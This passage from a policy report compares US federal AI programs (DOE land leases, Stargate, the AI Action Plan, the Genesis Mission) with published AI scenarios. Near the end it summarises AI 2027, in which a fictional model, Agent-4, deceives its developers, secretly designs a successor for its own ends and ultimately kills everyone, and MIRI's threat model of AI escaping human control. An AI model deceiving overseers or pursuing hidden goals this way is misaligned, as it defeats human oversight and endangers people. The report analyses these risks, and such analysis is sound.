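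The schedule is uncertain too. SB Energy told Ohio regulators that it planned to begin construction in October 2026. But Tim Walsh, the assistant energy secretary in charge of cleanup, later told a Cincinnati television station that demolition was under way and construction would probably start the next year (WCPO, *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio*). County officials were still negotiating with the company in November. *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day* (Salley, 2026) reports that they approved a nonbinding term sheet on November 18, a few hours after negotiators finished it. Six days later, the county's lawyer told a packed public meeting that "nothing has been decided" (Tackett, 2026, *Pike County Residents Pack Waverly Meeting Over Data Center Term Sheet*).

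Walsh also said the project involved no public dollars, which is true only in a narrow sense. The draft terms published by Pike County (2026) would exempt each building from property tax for 15 years, in return for payments worth $1.5 billion if the company builds all 17. The gas plants depend on $33.3 billion from Japan, part of a $550 billion investment pledge in its trade deal with Washington, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026). Congress did not have to appropriate that money, but under the deal the US President selects the projects, and the American side receives most of the profits after Japan has recovered an agreed amount.

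The Department of Energy has recently begun to describe Portsmouth in grander terms, calling it the nation's largest "super intelligence center" in a November 2026 item in its *Portsmouth/Paducah Project Office* news list. The item does not explain the term, but the main tenant will be OpenAI, whose stated mission is to build AGI. AGI could therefore come out of a program that the government has promoted chiefly as a way to supply land and power.

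### Stargate

SoftBank and OpenAI had announced a much bigger plan before Wright took office. On 21 January 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman, SoftBank's Masayoshi Son and Oracle's Larry Ellison joined Trump at the White House to introduce Stargate, a company that would spend $500 billion over four years on data centers for OpenAI. They said it would invest $100 billion immediately. The first investors were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund. SoftBank would be responsible for financing and OpenAI for operations.

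The federal government pledged no money to Stargate. Data Center Frontier's *U.S. Advances AI Data Center Push with RFI for Infrastructure* (2025) describes the project as government-supported but privately funded. The support was mainly publicity and Trump's promise to use emergency declarations to help the companies get electricity. He had declared a national energy emergency the day before.

It was less clear whether the companies had the money. Elon Musk, who ran a rival AI company and was then advising Trump, wrote on X that they did not, and Altman replied that he was wrong. The partners had pledged to invest the $500 billion over four years and expected to borrow much of it. They could also raise it one site at a time, so the figure was closer to a target than a budget.

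The developer Crusoe had broken ground at the first site, in Abilene, Texas, in June 2024, seven months before the White House event. Crusoe built the data center with outside investors and lenders, Oracle leased it and installed the computers, and OpenAI rented the computing power from Oracle. The first part was running by September 2025. That month OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced five more sites, bringing their plans to nearly seven gigawatts of capacity and more than $400 billion in investment.

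These were still mostly plans. xAI's Colossus 2, at just under one gigawatt, still ranked above every Stargate site in Epoch AI's September 2026 list. But Stargate had computers running on private land while the Energy Department was still looking for tenants.

In announcing Stargate, OpenAI also said the partners looked forward to developing AI "and in particular AGI", and Son told reporters at the White House that AGI was coming very soon. Private companies therefore announced, in front of the President, a goal fairly close to the Commission's, but they did not offer the government any ownership of the result.

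### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its main AI strategy, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, on 23 July 2025, the day before the Energy Department chose its four sites. The plan lists about 90 actions for federal agencies. It argues that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. It compares this contest to the space race, which is closer to the Apollo model that Chessen and Martell prefer than to a secret weapons program.

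The Plan's race is to make American models, chips and software the most widely used, and to have enough power to run them, rather than to reach AGI. A country could lead this race with AI well short of AGI, and it would have to keep competing after it reached AGI.

The Plan asked agencies with "significant land portfolios" to identify sites for data centers (Marshall, 2025, *DOE picks 4 sites to build data centers on federal land*). It also called for faster permits and a larger electricity grid. Companies would build most of the data centers.

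The Plan called for highly secure data centers for the military and intelligence agencies. It also supported a program that gives academic researchers access to computers and models, partly through donations from technology companies, and suggested creating a better financial market for computing power so that smaller buyers could avoid long contracts with the big cloud providers. These measures would give the government some computing power of its own for limited purposes, but not a computer on which to train a rival to OpenAI's best model.

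One item in the Plan resembles the Commission's proposal. The Plan told the Defense Department to seek agreements with cloud companies guaranteeing it priority access to their computers in a national emergency. Unlike the DX rating the Commission wanted, this priority would apply only in an emergency and only to cloud computing. Otherwise the Plan did not take up the Commission's idea. It created no AGI program, asked for no multiyear contracts to build AGI and named nobody to run such an effort.

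The Plan gave more attention to the dangers of advanced models than the Commission had. It asked agencies to test them for national security risks and to fund research on controlling and understanding them. But it had no legal force of its own and provided no funding, so agencies needed existing powers, new executive orders or appropriations from Congress to act on it.

The six questions bring out how differently the government was involved in each case.

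| | Federal land program | Stargate | AI Action Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is AGI the stated goal? | No, though OpenAI is the largest tenant | Yes, according to OpenAI | No |
| Who pays? | Developers and lenders, with Japanese money for Portsmouth's gas plants | The partners, outside investors and lenders | Companies for most infrastructure; agencies for their own needs |
| Who owns the result? | The government keeps its land; companies keep buildings, computers and models | The companies | Companies keep their models |
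| Who directs the work? | The department picks sites and developers; tenants decide what to train | OpenAI | The White House sets priorities for agencies |
| One project or several? | Several sites with separate developers | One venture competing with other companies | Many programs |
| Does it have legal force? | Executive orders bind the department; signed leases bind both sides | Only through private contracts | None by itself |

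### Rhetoric or the first stage of a state project

"Manhattan Project 2" could be read as a slogan. Wright was promoting an energy policy he already favored, in towns that are proud of their wartime history. His department had no AGI goal and left the research to companies. It was willing to turn down the offers it received at Oak Ridge, which would be strange for a project that had to succeed as soon as possible.

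The first things a government provides to a crash program, such as land, supplies and power, can look mundane. Within days of his appointment in September 1942, Groves approved the purchase of land at Oak Ridge and obtained the right to use the highest wartime priority rating for supplies. The Army liked Oak Ridge partly because the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, could provide electricity. If AI companies now need sites and electricity more than money, the same kind of help could be the most useful thing Washington can give them.

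The comparison is weaker on ownership. Groves acquired land for plants that the government would own, to make a product it would keep, whereas Wright's department is leasing land to companies that will own what they build and sell what they make. A lack of land also probably wasn't holding the companies back, since Stargate and xAI found private sites and had large data centers running before the department signed up a developer at Portsmouth.

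Electricity is a better example of the government's importance. Portsmouth's gas plants may depend on a trade deal that only Washington could negotiate, and a President who chooses where Japanese money goes has real influence over which data centers can grow. So the project is more than rhetoric, but it is still state sponsorship rather than state direction. Biden's order came closer to direction, because companies that wanted the land would have had to accept rules about security and testing.

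A later administration could put such rules into new leases but would have much less power over companies that had already signed. Owning the land under a data center does not give the government a right to the chips or models inside it. If the government wanted Portsmouth's computers for an AGI project in 2030, it would probably have to persuade OpenAI to share them, place a priority order under the Defense Production Act, or find a legal way to take them and pay for them.

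## The Genesis Mission

Wright's Energy Department had offered AI companies little besides land for their data centers. Through the Genesis Mission, it also offers them its laboratories and decades of scientific data, and in return it wants to use their models and computers.

President Trump created the program on 24 November 2025 by signing Executive Order 14363, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). In it, he called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". He said the wartime project was instrumental to victory in the Second World War and a critical basis for founding the Energy Department and its national laboratories. That history helps to explain why the department's officials use the comparison so often. All 17 of its laboratories, which still include Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, are taking part in Genesis.

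Trump compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project only in urgency and ambition. He did not propose military command, general secrecy or a single product as the goal.

Neither AGI nor superintelligence appears in the order. Trump began with a "race for global technology dominance" in AI, as the Commission might have, but he defined the program as an effort "to accelerate the application of AI" to scientific discovery. Darío Gil, the under secretary for science and a former head of IBM's research division, directs the Genesis Mission. He complained in FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (2026) that people overlook that it is "AI for something".

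The Department of Energy has since adopted grander language. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes the projects the department funded in October as "Super Intelligence (SI)" for science. The projects are ordinary applications of AI, such as designing rugged microchips and running particle accelerators. The department says one project with "AI Advantage" in its title will train "SI models", so the new term seems to be little more than another name for AI.

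### The platform

The order directs the department to build, above all, the American Science and Security Platform, a shared system through which scientists can use federal computers, data and laboratory equipment.

Suppose a team wants a better electrolyte for batteries. An AI agent, a program that can carry out a series of steps by itself, searches federal databases and suggests 10,000 compounds. A model trained on chemistry picks the 200 most promising. A supercomputer simulates those in detail and rules out all but 20, and a robotic laboratory mixes and tests the 20 overnight. The results go back into the model, which makes better predictions in the next round. Scientists can already do each of these steps separately, and the platform is supposed to join them into what Gil calls an "internet of science".

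The department's laboratories have some of the world's best computers for simulation, which needs very precise arithmetic. Gil said in Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026) that the laboratories also needed a new generation of AI supercomputers. According to the computing specialist Glenn Lockwood, Lux at Oak Ridge and Equinox at Argonne will have about 10,000 AI chips each, which he considers modest. Solstice, also at Argonne, is supposed to have 100,000. On Berg and Ho's assumptions about speed and running time, Solstice could train a model with more computing power than xAI used for Grok 3, but still less than 1 percent of the computing power they estimated for a national AGI-scale project.

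Data may be the government's bigger advantage. In *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, gives the example of the Protein Data Bank, which began as a collection of protein structures at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Google DeepMind later used it to train AlphaFold, the Nobel Prize-winning model that predicts proteins' shapes. Much federal data is less tidy, so the order requires the department to digitize and standardize the data it uses and to record where it came from.

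The order also calls for foundation models for particular sciences. A foundation model is a large model, trained on a wide range of data, that others can adapt to their own tasks. The first under a new open-model program is Genesis-Science-1, which the department is developing with Arcee AI (2026). Arcee will train the model and find the computing power for it. The laboratories will supply data that has passed a release review, design realistic research tasks and judge the results. People will have to approve decisions the model makes about safety, security, publication and use of resources, and the model will not have general access to the department's systems.

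Anyone will be able to download the finished model. The department is also asking outsiders to contribute data and expertise, with a new application round about every three months (Bennet, 2026, *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models*). IFP thinks the department should be selective about building models because private companies already lead in scientific AI. But it sees some value in models that are open or that draw on the laboratories' special knowledge, and Genesis-Science-1 could fit both descriptions.

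The Department of Energy has released a free package of instructions and workflows for AI agents, which helps coding tools with tasks such as checking scientific software for safety problems (Executive Gov's *DOE Releases Genesis Agent Skills for AI-Driven Research* (2026)). It is also spending $30 million over three years on four test sites for laboratory robots, according to the department's *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science* (2026). Government laboratories pioneered automated research on materials, but IFP notes that startups such as Lila Sciences and Periodic Labs have now raised large sums to do it too.

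The battery example also suggests that the platform will help least where experiments take a long time to set up. Robots can test a liquid overnight, but a new particle detector takes years to build. Some fields also lack the data to train a useful model.

### Which deadlines the department met

Trump gave the energy secretary a series of deadlines, counted in days from the order.

| Deadline | Task | What happened |
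|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 (60 days) | Send the White House at least 20 scientific challenges | The department published 26 on 12 February |
| 30 days after that list | White House science adviser reviews it and coordinates a longer one with other agencies | The list grew to 33 in July |
| 22 February (90 days) | Identify available computing resources | Gil said that month that the program was on schedule |
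| 24 March (120 days) | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add more securely | A group was still working on cybersecurity and vetting in late March |
| 22 July (240 days) | Review robotic laboratories | The department announced four robotics test sites in October |
| 21 August (270 days) | Try to demonstrate a first working version of the platform | The department showed a video on 22 July |
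| 24 November (one year) | Report to the President | The order does not require the secretary to publish the report |

The Department of Energy promised its "lighthouse challenges" shortly before publishing them, according to *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026). The order set no date for publication, so the secretary may have sent the list to the White House on time. The department's slides *DOE Genesis Mission Launched* (2026), dated 27 March, describe an expert group that "is devising" the cybersecurity plan, which was due three days earlier.

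The August deadline mattered most because it was the first to require something people could use. The department held its demonstration a month early, at a summit in Washington, after what FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* called "several delays and false starts". Brian Spears, the program's technical director, told the audience that "we have a platform with a capital 'P' here today". The audience then watched a pre-recorded video, which disappointed some attendees.

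The most concrete feature in the video was a gateway to commercial AI models. A scientist could choose a model and start working without waiting for a government purchase. Partners would log in with their existing institutional accounts. Gina Tourassi, who oversees computing research at Oak Ridge, said this had been hard to arrange, technically and administratively.

A common login will save scientists time, but it falls far short of an automated laboratory that improves its own experiments. The order only required the secretary to "seek to demonstrate" a first version of the platform on at least one of the national challenges, if funds were available. The department met the date, but it is less clear that it met this lenient requirement, because FedScoop's account does not mention such a demonstration.

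### The terms for companies

The order requires the energy secretary to write standard agreements for outside partners, such as the cooperative research and development agreement, which federal laboratories have used since the 1980s. Under this type of agreement, the laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but it cannot pay the partner. The partner can negotiate a license to inventions that come out of the work, and the government keeps the right to use them.

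Trump left the secretary to decide who owns discoveries. The secretary must write "clear policies" on ownership, licensing, trade secrets and commercial use, including for innovations from experiments that an AI system directs. American courts have ruled that only a human can be an inventor under patent law. If OpenAI's agent used a university's data to propose a new alloy, and a robot at Argonne then made it, the university, Argonne and OpenAI might each have a claim, or nobody might be able to patent it.

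Outside partners also have to follow rules on classified information, privacy and exports, and the department must vet everyone who wants to use the platform. These rules protect the government's data and computers, but they do not require a company to test or secure the models it trains in its own data centers. President Biden's conditions for federal land would have required that.

On 18 December 2025, the Department of Energy announced agreements with 24 organizations "interested in collaborating" (*Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*, 2026). The organizations included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, xAI and Nvidia. The agreements were memorandums of understanding, which record an intention to work together and usually don't commit anyone to spend money.

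Anthropic's role was soon in doubt. A dispute with the Defense Department in late February 2026 led to a government-wide ban on the company's technology, and Anthropic sued the administration. FedScoop's *Energy Department sets up $293M funding opportunity for Genesis Mission teams* reported that by mid-March Anthropic's name had disappeared from the list of collaborators on the Genesis website. The Energy Department told FedScoop that it was reviewing its contracts with Anthropic on Trump's orders, but did not directly answer questions about the company's place in Genesis. A government that believed it was in a race to AGI would have had a strong reason to keep a leading American developer in the program.

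In February the department also started a consortium through which companies could offer help. By July it had 41 industry, nonprofit and philanthropic members that had pledged more than $800 million, according to the Department of Energy (2026). That total includes cash, computing time, cloud credits, access to models and expertise. Companies may value their noncash contributions at the price they charge customers, which can be much more than the cost of providing them.

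### Where the money comes from

The order provided no money, as McKenzie (2025) pointed out in *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI*. In seven places, the order makes some or all of the work depend on available appropriations.

Congress had already provided a little money. Besides the $150 million for scientific AI models, the July 2025 tax and spending law gave $115 million to the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. According to IFP, most of the other money has come from the department's ordinary annual budget. Lockwood likewise says that Genesis started without extra funding and that the grants offered in March 2026 were not new investment.

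The Department of Energy announced $320 million in December 2025, mainly for the platform, and offered $293 million in March 2026 for research teams. Small teams could get $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months of work, and larger teams could get funding for three years. The call attracted more than 5,000 submissions, according to *Genesis Mission highlights research advancements*. In July the department chose 278 projects, 168 of them led by universities, 87 by national laboratories and 19 by companies. In its announcement, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026), the department warned that it still had to negotiate the awards and could withdraw them.

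The October awards gave 12 large teams an average of about $13 million each and brought the total to 297 projects. UA.News' *US DOE announces $159M in AI grants for science*, citing Science News, puts first-year spending on the projects at $434 million. That is about 50 percent more than the department first offered, but only about 0.3 percent of the $128 billion it would take today to match the Manhattan Project's peak-year spending as a share of the economy.

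The administration has announced a much larger figure for the government as a whole, more than $5 billion in commitments from more than 15 agencies, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The Defense Department expects to contribute over $200 million for fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion the next year, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) is spending over $400 million on 20 test sites, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). These are the agencies' own commitments, and the later ones depend on what Congress appropriates. Some of the money would probably have gone to AI research anyway.

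*The Genesis Mission*, a guide to the program by the consultancy Everglade, lists a five-year, $1 billion partnership between the United States and Japan. Japan's reported share is $500 million. This is separate from the $33.3 billion in Japanese investment for Portsmouth's gas plants.

Nobody has given a total cost. Gil declined to give one in February. In April the department's chief of staff, Carl Coe, said it was hard to define "exactly how much it is we need", according to FedScoop's *Energy needs 'a lot more' funding to reach Genesis Mission goals*.

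### Doubling scientific productivity

The Department of Energy promised to "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade" in *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), a press release issued the same day as the order. This is the program's best-known target, but it does not appear in the order. Productivity would have to grow by about 7 percent a year to double in ten years.

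Productivity is output divided by cost. The cost is fairly easy to estimate, and Gil says the country spends $1 trillion a year on research and development. The output could be papers, patents, medicines or cheaper electricity. Papers are the easiest to count but would be a poor measure, because a laboratory that used AI to write twice as many could meet the target without discovering anything more.

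Productivity can also appear to rise when spending falls. Suppose a research office lost 13 percent of its budget and its scientists published the same number of papers the next year, based on work they had already done. Papers per dollar would rise by 15 percent, and the damage would not show until later.

Economists have tried to measure the effect of research on growth. In 2020 Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues estimated that American research productivity was falling by half about every 13 years, as new ideas became harder to find. If that continued for a decade, productivity would drop to about 59 percent of its present level. For productivity to be double today's level by then, AI would have to make research about 3.4 times as productive as it would otherwise be.

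Gil told Nextgov that there were many ways to grade the program, including whether it creates frontier models designed for science. Building such a tool would be an achievement, but it would not prove that research has become more productive. The secretary's annual report has to cover publications, prototypes and "measurable scientific advances", but again there is no stated method for combining them. In October 2026, almost a year after setting the goal, the department launched an initiative in metascience, the study of how research works, to help reach it. The initiative could produce a useful measure.

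Some of Gil's other targets are easier to check. In Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026), he listed quantum computers that correct their own errors by 2028, commercially viable fusion plants in the 2030s and 100,000 trained scientists and engineers within a decade. The fusion and quantum industries were pursuing the first two before Genesis existed, so even meeting them would leave some doubt about how much Genesis contributed.

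IFP wanted the department to adopt more numerical goals and fewer challenges. It pointed out that the Manhattan Project had one goal, while Genesis had 26, from fusion energy to predicting water supplies. The department's March call for proposals then listed 21 priorities that only partly matched the 26. IFP also thought building a general platform and solving particular problems were different jobs, and that the department should decide which came first.

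The department instead expanded the list to 33. IFP acknowledges a political reason for doing so. The national laboratories specialize in different subjects, so a longer list can include more of them, and members of Congress may not support a program that leaves out the laboratory in their state. But the longer list also spreads $434 million over almost 300 teams.

### What Genesis might displace

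Many scientists worry less about the program itself than about what the government will cut to pay for it. When the Department of Energy announced a reorganization in November 2025, Adrian Cho reported fears that its Office of Science, the country's largest funder of the physical sciences, would shrink into an office for leftover research. "We can't abandon the rest of science," one longtime observer told him.

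The administration's next budget request gave them more reason to worry. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Request Narrative SC Overview* requested about $7.14 billion for the Office of Science, $1.1 billion less than Congress had provided for 2026. The administration also requested $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum to set up AI supercomputers. The total for the two offices would barely change, but a large sum would move from general science to AI and computing.

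The proposal would cut the Basic Energy Sciences program by 20 percent, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). The program supports research in chemistry and materials and runs the x-ray sources that scientists use in that research. Genesis needs data from this kind of research to train its models, so the cut could eventually hurt Genesis too.

Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under Biden, argued in Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that Genesis should be one part of federal research and could not replace the work of other agencies. Representative Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, said at a December 2025 hearing that she was enthusiastic about Genesis, but that the administration had ended billions of dollars in Energy Department grants and "fired world-class scientists" (AIP).

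Gil agrees with his critics that science needs more money. He said in Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) that for Genesis to last, Congress would have to increase research funding and pass a bipartisan law establishing the program. But the administration he works for has asked Congress to cut his department's science budget. In November 2026, he disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026).

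Both sides may be partly right. If the department reserves money for AI projects and renews a physicist's grant for less as a result, it has not taken away money she already had, but she has less to spend on physics. Because Congress has given Genesis little new money, most of what it spends has to come from funds the department could have used for something else.

When IFP wrote, before the July awards, Congress had not accepted the proposed shift. The House had signaled that it would leave out the $1.2 billion, and the Senate was still considering it. In September Congress passed a stopgap bill instead of a full-year budget. Using AI in the laboratories has support in both parties, and the Biden administration planned a similar program that never started.

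*The Genesis Mission*, an analysis by the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), is more sympathetic. It calls the program a big bet on AI and on the country's ability to coordinate its institutions. The July summit is some evidence that this coordination is working, at least on paper, since the department persuaded many other agencies to join.

### From a challenge to a reactor

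The largest single award went to nuclear energy. On 12 February 2026 the department included "Delivering Nuclear Energy that is Faster, Safer, Cheaper" among its 26 challenges. Unlike many of the others, this challenge set numerical targets, which were to build reactors twice as fast and cut their operating costs by more than half.

The work builds on digital twins at Idaho National Laboratory. A digital twin is a computer model of a real machine, often updated with readings from its sensors. Engineers can use one to test a change or look for early signs of a fault without touching the reactor.

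The March call for proposals invited teams to work on the challenge. On 22 July the department selected Prometheus, a project led by the Idaho laboratory, for $60 million over three years. It aims to halve reactor development times and operating costs, according to Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026). In October, Executive Gov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026) listed it among the large projects already announced, with backing from the department's Office of Nuclear Energy.

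The department took a little over five months to go from naming the problem to choosing a team and a budget, which is quick for a federal research program. The team has not had time to demonstrate a halving, and it will need to specify which reactor it is using as a baseline. The last new American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, started operating about seven years late. Builders had begun work before the design was complete. A good digital model might have helped with that, but it probably would not have prevented faulty construction work or the main contractor's bankruptcy.

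The nuclear project is typical of Genesis in another way, because it would be worth doing even if nobody ever built AGI. The order's answers to the six questions are:

1. *Is AGI the stated goal?* No. Trump wanted faster scientific discovery, although some of the work could also help companies build better models.
2. *Who pays?* Mostly the Energy Department, from its existing budget. Other agencies have made larger commitments for later years, and companies contribute computing power and models.
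3. *Who owns the result?* Companies keep the models they bring, and the government keeps its laboratories and data. The order leaves the ownership of discoveries to later policies and agreements.
4. *Who directs the work?* The department chooses the challenges and the teams. AI companies still decide which frontier models to build.
5. *Is it one project or several?* There is one shared platform, but almost 300 teams are working on 33 challenges.
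6. *Does the text have legal force?* It binds federal agencies as far as their funds and existing laws allow. It gives nobody a right to sue, and a later president could revoke it, which is why Gil wants Congress to pass a law.

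## How the official proposals compare with AI scenarios

Neither the Commission nor Trump explained in detail how a Manhattan Project for AI would unfold. AI forecasters have done so in scenarios, which are step-by-step stories, with dates, of how AI development could go. In two of the best-known scenarios, one published before the Commission's report and one after, the US government takes far more control than any official proposed.

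### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

Leopold Aschenbrenner published his essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He expects officials in Washington to grow more worried around 2026 or 2027 and start to ask whether they need an "AGI Manhattan Project". A few hundred leading researchers would then move to a secure site, and the country would build a trillion-dollar computing cluster at record speed. AI systems would be doing most AI research by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence would arrive by 2030.

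Aschenbrenner compares such a sudden change to the response to the COVID-19 pandemic. In February 2020 few officials took the virus seriously, but within weeks much of the country shut down and Congress approved trillions of dollars in spending. He thinks AI will eventually alarm the government in a similar way. An AI model might help novices make bioweapons or might hack critical systems on its own, or officials might discover that Chinese spies had infiltrated the leading AI companies. He expects the response to start late and go badly at first, as it did with the atomic bomb. After Einstein's letter to Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a $6,000 research grant, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941.

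Aschenbrenner expects a government project mainly because of security, which he thinks would be a sufficient reason by itself. He doubts that any private company can stop Chinese intelligence from stealing a model's weights once that becomes its top priority. The government could vet and monitor researchers, restrict where they work, and physically guard the data centers.

He also expects superintelligence to make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, so that a lead of a few months could decide a war. He does not want "random CEOs" to command a weapon like that. The government has courts, laws and generals who can refuse illegal orders, whereas the special structures AI companies set up to govern themselves "collapsed the first time they were tested". He was presumably thinking of OpenAI's board, which fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. Finally,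 he thinks competing companies would find it hard to slow down for safety, while a single project with a clear lead could do so.

Aschenbrenner imagines a joint venture between the AI companies, the big cloud providers and the government, perhaps arranged through defense contracts. He does not expect literal nationalization, though he allows that it might happen. The companies would "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) agree to merge, and Congress would fund the project. He suggests that the Senate confirm its leaders, since hardly anyone in Congress knew about the original Manhattan Project. Once the most dangerous period had passed, the companies could sell civilian products, just as Boeing used its experience with military bombers to build the 707 airliner.

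Aschenbrenner compares his plan to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The comparison makes the plan sound milder than it is, because those two companies compete with each other and can decide not to bid for a contract. Under his plan, the AI companies would have merged and the government would be "at the helm", which would be state control even if shareholders kept their shares.

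### Step by step in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) came out in April 2025, five months after the Commission's report. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, also used to work at OpenAI. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain trains a series of models, from Agent-1 to Agent-5, and uses each to speed up research on the next. The government becomes more involved as the models improve.

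| Date in the story | OpenBrain's AI | What the US government does |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | Agent-1 speeds up AI research | The Defense Department expands its contracts with OpenBrain |
| February 2027 | Agent-2 is almost as good at hacking as the best humans | The President considers nationalization and puts it off. After China steals the model, he sends military and intelligence staff to protect OpenBrain and approves cyberattacks on DeepCent |
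| May 2027 | Agent-3 writes code better than any human | A defense contract requires security clearances for everyone working on the models |
| August 2027 | Research on AI methods moves 25 times faster than humans alone could manage | The White House tightens chip export controls, wiretaps OpenBrain's employees and plans for seizing other American companies' data centers |
| October 2027 | Agent-4 surpasses humans at AI research and appears to be deceiving them | Officials join company leaders on an Oversight Committee |
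| November 2027, in one ending | OpenBrain uses a weaker but safer model | The President closes rival companies' AGI projects |

Nationalization first comes up in February 2027, when OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to officials. A staff member writes the President a memo with options ranging from doing nothing to taking over the company. His tech industry advisers warn that nationalization would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", so he adds security requirements to OpenBrain's defense contract instead.

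By August the White House has a more drastic plan in case China catches up. The government would use the Defense Production Act to take data centers from the other American AI companies and give them to OpenBrain, raising OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 percent to 50 percent, compared with DeepCent's 10 percent. In a note, Kokotajlo and Lifland admit that this would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the companies' chief executives resisted. They understate the problem, because the Act no longer allows such seizures.

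In October a whistleblower tells the *New York Times* that Agent-4 may be working against the company that made it. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs down when employees protest. It settles for the Oversight Committee, through which officials and company leaders manage OpenBrain together. The committee must then decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story splits into two endings.

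In the race ending of *AI 2027*, which follows a 6–4 vote to continue, Agent-4 secretly designs a successor to serve its own purposes. Officials come to depend on the new system, which seems loyal and gives excellent advice. China offers large concessions for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders tell the President there is no reason to stop while America is winning, and in 2030 the AI kills everyone.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way, and OpenBrain eventually shuts Agent-4 down. To protect the American lead, the President uses the Defense Production Act to close the AGI projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this "soft nationalization". It works because the companies agree to accept token payments and not sue. In return, their leaders join OpenBrain and share power there with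 government officials under the President.

In *AI 2027*, the government takes the most control in the slowdown ending, where humanity survives, but Kokotajlo and colleagues explicitly decline to endorse either ending. In their short summary, they point out that a small committee in charge of superintelligence could seize power permanently. In the slowdown ending, the committee uses its power in ways that are "largely good for the world", mostly by luck.

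Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo's team disagree about what government involvement would achieve. Aschenbrenner trusts an official chain of command to keep any one person from having too much power. In *AI 2027*, the same arrangement gives a handful of officials and executives the chance to take over the world. Aschenbrenner also wants Congress to provide oversight, but Kokotajlo and Lifland expect it to be too slow, divided and poorly informed to stop OpenBrain.

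Kokotajlo and colleagues are much less sure of their scenario from 2027 on. Through 2026, they mostly extended existing trends. After that, AI speeds up its own development in the scenario, and they say that actual progress could plausibly be about five times faster or slower.

### The National Project in MIRI's research agenda

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned for years that advanced AI could cause human extinction, takes a more abstract approach. Its report *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four ways the world could respond to advanced AI and lists about 400 research questions. One response is a "US National Project", in which the government races to build advanced AI and gain control of AI development worldwide. Barnett and Scher based it on earlier writing by Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei, the chief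 executive of Anthropic.

Barnett and Scher give no dates for the project in their summary. They list what the government would have to do for it to succeed:

1. Keep its lead over other countries.
2. Keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.
3. Avoid a war.
4. Build the AI despite possible limits on hardware or software.
5. Avoid building a system that escapes human control.
6. Turn better AI into a decisive advantage over rivals.
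7. Stop anyone from using the project to seize power at home.

They do not estimate the odds of completing all seven steps, but failure at any one could ruin the project or make it pointless. If the government had an independent 90 percent chance of success at each step, it would complete all seven a little less than half the time.

Barnett and Scher also rate each response on four dangers.

| | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
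|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, much like today | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries deter each other with sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| International ability to halt AI | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

Compared with light regulation, a national project would make it harder for terrorists to get powerful models, but Barnett and Scher think it would make war and dictatorship more likely. A permanent dictatorship is an example of "lock-in", which means that the world gets stuck with something bad. They want countries to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and eventually to use it.

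The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgments. Someone who thinks AI will be fairly easy to control would see less risk of losing control in the first two responses, and might then accept a higher risk of war in exchange for less terrorism. Barnett and Scher also ask how a national project could recognize that its strategy had become too dangerous and change course. The Commission did not raise that question, which is worth answering whether or not one accepts the ratings.

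### What the official texts leave out

The Commission's recommendation and Trump's order creating the Genesis Mission are the easiest official proposals to compare with the scenarios, because both are formal documents that call for a program.

| | Situational Awareness | *AI 2027* | Commission, 2024 | Genesis Mission, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Alarming AI abilities or the discovery of Chinese spies | Hacking ability, a stolen model and signs of deception | Competition with China | Competition in technology |
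| Goal | Superintelligence under government command | A lead over China, then control of OpenBrain | AGI | Faster scientific discovery |
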